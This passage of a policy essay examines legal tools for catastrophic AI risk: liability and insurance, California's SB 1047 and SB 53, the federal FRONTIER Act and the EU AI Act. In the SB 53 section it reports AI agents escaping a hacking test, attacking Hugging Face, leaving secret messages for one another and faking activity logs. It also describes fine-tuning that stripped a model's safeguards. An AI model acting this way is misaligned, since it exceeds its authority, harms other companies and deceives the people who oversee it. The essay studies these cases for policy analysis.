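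Supporters reply that the Act guarantees money that victims might get later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a company's liability always has a limit, because a bankrupt company stops paying. If an uninsured company worth $5 billion does $100 billion of damage, its victims can collect at most $5 billion. A law that caps liability at $20 billion and requires insurance for that amount would give them four times as much, and the premiums would give the company a reason to be careful.

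Trout's reply is convincing if the alternative is a company with no insurance and few assets. But it doesn't remove the subsidy, because somebody else still bears the remaining $80 billion.

### Naming the harm and leaving the cause open

Congress specified a kind of harm and who would pay for it, without having to predict which pump or valve would fail. It left operators and insurers to find the likely causes. A similar law for AI could apply whether a model helped make a pathogen, attacked the electricity grid or escaped its developer's control. The third premise of the impracticality argument, that each scenario needs a different law, therefore seems not to apply to liability.

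Making developers pay for harm also partly answers Dickinson's complaint that legislators know too little to write good rules. If a safety test costs $10 million and reduces a developer's expected damages by $15 million, the developer has a reason to run it even if legislators don't know the test exists.

Legislators do have to say which harms count. The Price-Anderson Act covers physical installations and radioactive material, which are fairly easy to identify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. Trout suggests several criteria, including the cost of the damage, the technical failure involved, the kind of weapon and whether the incident affects critical infrastructure. A dollar threshold, which California legislators also used in their AI safety bill SB 1047, requires little foresight, while a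 list of technical failures requires much more and could leave out the one that occurs.

### Weil's proposal for AI

Trout would copy the nuclear scheme closely. Developers alone would be liable for the most serious AI incidents, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes three changes to the law. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

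The first is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. At present a victim would usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. In his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil points out that declining to build the system doesn't count as such a precaution. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of keeping a tiger and blasting with dynamite. Courts could add advanced AI to that category, or a state legislature could tell them to.

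His second change, the most original, would have courts add punitive damages when a system causes a harm its developer can pay for and the same weakness could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. The added damages would account for the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million harm, and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages. Each risk has an expected loss of $10 million, but ordinary damages would make the developer pay only for the first.

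If q is the probability of the catastrophe, L its size and s the probability of the smaller harm, the punitive damages must be

qL ÷ s = $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million.

The developer then has a 10% chance of paying $200 million, made up of $100 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. Its expected payment is $20 million, which equals the expected loss from both risks.

This would require two changes to American law, which reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks courts have the power to make these changes but legislatures are more likely to. The Price-Anderson Act is of little help as a model here because it restricts punitive damages.

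Third, developers would have to buy liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't get an affordable policy would not be allowed to proceed. This would restrain executives who underestimate the danger. It would also give insurers much of the power of a licensing agency, although voters could not remove them for using it badly.

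A statute could set out all three rules before the first serious accident. Courts announce their rules only as they decide cases, and if AI improves very quickly, much stronger systems might arrive before the first cases are decided. Weil has kept the same basic plan, and its three elements appear in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February.

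### Bills and insurance exclusions in 2025 and 2026

Legislators have considered narrower changes. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Claimants would generally have to show a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their harm.

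Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. That month the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules, mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Some insurers, meanwhile, have been preparing to cover less. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. All American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, which the Price-Anderson scheme covers, so an exclusion doesn't mean that a risk is uninsurable. But no comparable federal scheme accompanied the AI exclusions, so a victim could win a lawsuit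 against a defendant with neither insurance nor enough money to pay.

### Companies that cannot pay

Even a rich developer could not pay for the largest harms. In the earlier example, each of the 50 scenarios had an expected loss of $10 billion. If the chance of a related smaller harm were 10%, the punitive damages Weil proposes would be $100 billion, enough to bankrupt many companies. Once a company expects to go bankrupt, a larger award gives it no further reason to be careful.

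A common pool would help less in AI than it does in nuclear power, because fewer companies could contribute. Six developers would each have to pay $2.5 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, or about $33 billion to raise $200 billion. They would also owe this money just after a catastrophe caused by one company's AI, which could ruin investors' confidence in all of them. In 2002, a witness before the United States Senate similarly questioned whether nuclear plant owners could still be relied on to pay their share after the industry's restructuring, even though that share was only $80–90 million per reactor.

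Governments can add public money to private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty under which private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million. Trout expects governments to cover the AI risks that private insurers can't. Public money compensates victims, but it doesn't make developers more careful unless the government charges them for the risk.

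Trout and Weil disagree about how much developers should have to pay. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably not make companies more careful and would reduce how much AI they develop. He sees this as a drawback because AI may bring large benefits. Weil wants developers to invest more in safety and to train and release powerful systems more slowly. A legislator who thinks the main danger is building such systems too soon should therefore find Trout's argument for a cap unconvincing.

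### Harms that nobody survives to sue for

Courts could not make a developer pay damages if an AI system caused human extinction or took control of the country. Ordinary liability therefore gives developers no financial incentive to prevent these outcomes, although they would still want to survive. Weil's punitive damages are meant to provide that incentive, but courts could award them only if smaller accidents happened first.

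The earlier example shows how much depends on how often they happen:

| Chance of the smaller harm | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion |
| None | No amount would work |

Weil accepted, in reply to a reader of his summary, that his scheme would not work very well if developers expect such warnings to be rare. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can do limited damage before a catastrophe happens. A court would still have to decide how closely that kind of damage is connected to a catastrophe.

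Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. In the example, a filter that stopped every small accident would save the developer $20 million in expected payments while reducing expected harm by only $10 million. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This is sensible but would be hard to apply, because a court would have to judge how much an untried precaution would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that did not occur.

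The court would also have to estimate the probability of that disaster. If one expert witness puts it at one in 100,000 and another at one in 10,000, the right award is $100 million by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. With liability, legislators don't have to forecast how strong AI will cause harm, but under Weil's version judges and juries would have to do much of that forecasting.

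### Proving what caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim must still prove that the defendant's system caused the harm. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system. This is plausible when a company's own agent breaks into a computer, since the company may have kept records of what the agent did, but much less plausible when somebody uses a model whose weights are public.

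In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment on a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model refused to help a user acquire the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, after which it gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. If a criminal did the same and released a disease, victims would have to show which model the criminal had used and that the criminal couldn't have succeeded without it. They might also have to show that Meta should pay for what somebody else did to its model.

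Nuclear law makes the plant operator responsible even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, which avoids arguments about who should pay. Trout would make AI developers responsible in the same way. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on nuclear law for its argument about operators who fail to take adequate security measures. Making one company responsible helps victims know whom to sue, but it gives the businesses that adapt and use a model less reason to be careful. It also doesn't help victims who can't show that AI was involved. Even at Three Mile Island, where everyone knew which reactor had failed, litigation continued until 2003.

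### Insurers without loss data

Insurers of AI catastrophes have no past accidents to use in setting premiums, whereas motor insurers have millions. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in 1957, and Trout thinks AI insurers could manage as they did, by studying how accidents might happen and inspecting the companies they cover. A pool also removes a common obstacle to insurers funding safety research, which is that their competitors benefit without paying.

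His best evidence is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Members of the industry's mutual insurer have to join it. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Few AI auditors have shown similar power over the companies they examine.

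*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers try hard to price the risk at each site accurately and appear to succeed for the part they bear. But their policies have limits, and an insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $200 billion, so it has no direct financial reason to work out which is more likely. These limits let insurers offer cover without loss data, but their premiums provide little information about the largest harms.

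Insurers may also find AI harder to inspect. Reactors of the same type change little from year to year, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year, each with new abilities. *Catastrophic Liability* concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear energy.

These limits explain why legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Arbel and colleagues want oversight during research and development, before harm occurs. The nuclear precedent supports Weil's opponents on this point. Insurance executives who studied reactors for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 considered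 it "absolutely necessary" that the government keep an expert safety committee and enforce stringent standards before licensing a reactor.

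## Requiring disclosure: California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

Under liability law, legislators learn about many dangers only after an accident. A disclosure law makes developers report what they know about their models' risks beforehand, which gives legislators better evidence for deciding whether to impose stricter rules. California adopted this approach after a more ambitious one failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

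### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to any "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have applied to some models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data). From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year.

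Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

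The first three describe dangers that people had already thought of. The fourth would have applied to catastrophes nobody had listed, which partly answers the complaint that legislators cannot write a law for every scenario. But it was too vague for a developer to know exactly what to prevent.

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would normally have decided when to order a shutdown, after describing the conditions in its plan and considering whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought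 enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

The bill required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model could cause a critical harm, and barred release if the risk was unreasonable. It set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered several factors, including how the developer's safety plan compared with those of developers of similar models. The standard could therefore have risen without a new statute as the industry learned, but it would have stayed low if every company was careless.

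Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and then $300 million. Because the maximum rose with the cost of training, legislators did not have to guess how expensive future models would be.

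### The charge of science fiction

Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom during the debate, and some technology executives dismissed them as "science fiction", as Mission Local recalled in September 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms. He thought the question was whether large AI models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

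Wiener's reply works well for the first two kinds of harm, since terrorists and hackers exist. It worked less well for the third in 2024, because no AI system was known to have committed a serious crime on its own until the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Wiener now maintains that he was right and his critics were wrong. The break-in shows that AI agents can attack another company without anybody telling them to, but it caused no reported deaths and is weak evidence about mass casualties.

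The bill also did not depend on when such models would arrive. If no model could cause a critical harm, developers would still have paid for security, tests and audits, and the state for a new supervisory board. That money might have been wasted, but the developers paying their share would already have spent $100 million on training.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and thought California might have to act alone. His objections were to the bill's design.

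Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Any compute threshold has this weakness. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also limited most of its duties to companies with large revenues.

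He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. How people use a model matters a great deal when a hospital or bank relies on it for important decisions, but it matters less for weapons, because someone could get help designing a pathogen from the same general-purpose chatbot that others use for homework.

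Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with Newsom's demand for safety protocols. Mowshowitz thought the bill's main effect was to make companies that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow such protocols. But the bill also required audits and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so Newsom could consistently want protocols and oppose the other requirements. However, much of the evidence Newsom asked for was inside the companies, and without a law they could choose how much of it to share.

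### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as a "light-touch approach" meant to carry out the group's recommendations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

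A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The plan must explain how the developer:

- decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- reduces the risks it finds
- uses outside experts
- protects unreleased models from theft
- manages the risks of using its models internally.

When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

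Companies write these plans themselves, without a standard set by the legislature, and the state can fine them for breaking their promises. This goes further than the White House accord, which no court can enforce. But it rewards vagueness, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run 20 named tests. A company can also weaken its plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

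The duty most relevant to the Singularity covers developers' internal use of their models, including models the public may never see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, they would probably do so inside a company before it released them, so a law that applied only at release would come too late.

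The table compares the two measures.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that have over $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal, but the developer must publish a summary of its assessments |
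| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year | No duty |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

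A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

Legislators also narrowed the bill as it went through the Assembly. In July 2025 the committee proposed requiring companies to undergo yearly audits from 2030 and to disclose whether they could shut down their models. Neither requirement is in the final law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

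The definition of catastrophic risk also changed. The July version covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50, but counts only a single incident. If an AI system carried out 20 separate cyberattacks that each did $100 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no attack would reach the threshold.

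The final law also has no equivalent of SB 1047's "other grave harms". It lists three routes to catastrophe: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. Good's intelligence explosion would count only if it led to one of these.

### The evidence dilemma

Supporters of disclosure law argue that it gives governments evidence they need and cannot easily get otherwise. The Assembly committee quoted the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, on the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to reduce. Collingridge's dilemma develops slowly, as people come to depend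 on a technology, whereas here the opportunity to act could disappear in months, before anybody depends on the new systems.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. It points out that people used similar demands to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It recommends that the first AI rules help people identify and study the risks. The comparison with tobacco is limited, because tobacco companies knew a good deal about smoking that disclosure would have revealed, while an AI company may not know what its next model will be able to do.

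The waiting example from the section on the White House illustrates the value of such evidence. With a 30% chance of harm, passing a law at once gained 12 units on average, while waiting gained 22.5q, where q is the chance of a timely warning. If q is 0.4, waiting gains only 9 units, so the government should pass the law at once. But suppose it can first pass a disclosure law that reduces the average gain by 1 unit.

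| Chance of a timely warning under the disclosure law | Gain from disclosure, then waiting | Better than acting at once (12)? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.25 | No |
| 0.58 | 12.05 | Barely |
| 0.7 | 14.75 | Yes |

The disclosure law imposes little burden, but whether it is the best choice depends almost entirely on how many real warnings it catches. If it misses most of them, the government has given up a useful law for paperwork. The government must also act on the warnings it receives, and legislators cannot guarantee that it will.

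Disclosure does not require lawmakers to foresee which catastrophe will happen, but they have to decide in advance what a warning looks like. In SB 53 they did so by defining a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
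3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth can give a warning before anyone is harmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

SB 53 had its first serious test when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

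The first three kinds of incident clearly did not apply, because there were no reported injuries and no sign of catastrophic damage. The fourth is less clear. METR investigators found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The statute makes an exception for evaluations only in this fourth category, and only for tests designed to provoke deception. The agents broke out during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying the law applies to incidents outside an evaluation. Reasonable officials could still disagree about whether faked logs and an attack by about 700 agents showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow also gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings.

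Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text partly supports him. It would have required developers to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own without a user's request or because important technical controls failed. Both happened here, and neither had to cause a death to be reportable. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack had not demonstrably increased that risk.

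OpenAI had no legal duty to report, so the public learned the details from the company and from investigators it had let in. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Under a law requiring audits, an outside auditor would not have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate and could have had broader access.

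Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is only partly true. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, for instance, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. But the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The department can also only make recommendations, whereas under SB 1047 an agency could have changed the compute thresholds itself.

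OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed monitoring models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The proposal might not cover incidents like the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents, unless that also put confidential information at risk. A broader rule could require a report whenever a model acts outside its authorised limits and affects somebody else's computers, whether or not it takes data.

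### Compliance with SB 53 so far

The public can read the companies' safety plans, but it has seen little of what they tell the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 1 January 2027. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but by early September there was no public sign of a fine under SB 53.

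Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed incident report could show criminals how to repeat an attack. But it also makes the law harder to judge. If the first summary lists no incidents, the models may have been safe, companies may have failed to report, or the definition of an incident may have excluded everything that went wrong.

California officials already want to go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of the same elements two years earlier. His administration now has more evidence, though most of it came from incidents that SB 53 did not require anyone to report.

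New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and, like California's law, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California left out. If both work as intended, legislators can compare them with California's law to see whether auditors find problems that companies would not have reported. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that how California carries out its law also matters beyond the state.

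### Should Congress override the states?

Congress could end this experiment by passing a federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the policy analyst Adam Thierer defended pre-emption, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would burden developers and slow American innovation, and that Congress should set a national framework instead. There is also a democratic argument for pre-emption. A company generally trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a strict California rule can determine what people in Ohio can use, even though they have no vote in California.

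The cost argument is stronger against hundreds of separate bills than against SB 53. A start-up that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under the law, and a company with revenues above $500 million can afford to publish a safety plan. California legislators also allowed for a national system by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

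Pre-emption also carries the risk that a mistake in one definition would affect the whole country. This risk matters more when nobody knows which rules will work, because if three states try different rules, one of them may catch a warning that the others miss. Pre-emption is therefore easier to defend if the federal law is at least as good as the state laws it replaces.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

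### The FRONTIER Act

In July the two sponsors turned one part of that draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

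The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
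| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a licensed private verifier assess its safety continuously |

The second tier's lower revenue threshold improves on SB 53. A company that raised billions from investors to build strong AI but sold few products could fall below California's $500 million threshold. The main federal duties would apply to it once its revenue reached $50 million over three years.

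The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also corrects the weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without requiring death or injury. Agents that escape a test and attack another company would probably meet that definition. The bill's weakness is that the new under secretary of commerce who oversees it may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law.

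The verifier's task requires more foresight than the rest of the bill. The verifier must judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much. Legislators would leave this forecast to a private firm whose licence depends partly on getting it right.

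If the verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

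Because the Secretary acts on a danger that is already present or impending, this power does not require predicting years ahead how strong AI will arrive, but it does require recognising the danger in time. Three days could be too long if a model is already copying itself onto other computers, and an official who must defend the decision in court may hesitate. The bill would also stop every other federal agency from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could step in on those grounds if the Secretary made the wrong decision. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 takes a different approach to emergency powers.

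In return for these federal duties, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the sponsors mean. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate how people use AI. On substance, this would be a good exchange for Californians, because the federal bill has audits, a broader definition of an incident and an emergency power that SB 53 lacks. But if federal officials enforced it badly, California could not compensate with stricter rules of its own.

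### After the midterms

The House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan showed no further action by 9 September. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Trahan is preparing a different version. Lau and colleagues cite a November report in Politico that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

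The last of these changes would bear most directly on the Singularity, because recursive self-improvement is the process that Good argued would lead to an intelligence explosion. Congress could make this change without predicting when or whether such an explosion will happen. But it would have to define "little human involvement", which is hard when engineers approve work that AI systems have planned and written. Even so, audited figures would be considerably better than the present evidence, such as METR's rough estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

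The midterm elections gave such a bill a better chance of passing the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. House Democrats have not agreed on how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

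The Senate and the President are larger obstacles. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it. Trahan would therefore need Republican support, and her weaker form of pre-emption may make that harder to win.

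States may act first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and will hold 30 governorships. If several of those states copy Illinois and require audits, AI companies may come to prefer a strict federal law to a growing number of state laws, and ask Republicans to vote for it.

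## Regulating by computing power: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union already imposes some of the duties that American legislators are still debating. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to look for serious dangers, reduce them, and report incidents. European legislators couldn't know what future models would be able to do, so they decided which ones needed extra scrutiny by how much computing power went into training them.

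### The list of uses in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use into unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software for ranking job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements, while an ordinary chatbot would only have had to tell people they were talking to a machine.

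This scheme suited software built for one job. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could rank job applicants, mark essays and help write malicious software, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these. The scheme would have let the Commission add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas, so the Commission could not have used that power to regulate the model itself.

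National governments and the European Parliament both had to agree to the law, and each rewrote the proposal. The governments' version of December 2022 would have extended the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. Parliament's version of June 2023 set separate requirements for the underlying models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models, but in December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for them.

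This history supports the impracticality argument, since a list of foreseeable uses went out of date before it became law. Europe avoided the worst consequences partly because it legislates slowly. If it had passed the 2021 text within a year, the new law would barely have covered ChatGPT.

The list remains in the final Act alongside the new chapter, and the list has caused most of the delays. The high-risk rules depend on detailed technical standards, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

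### Which models the rules cover

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* gives the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The strictest duties apply only if such a model poses a "systemic risk". This risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

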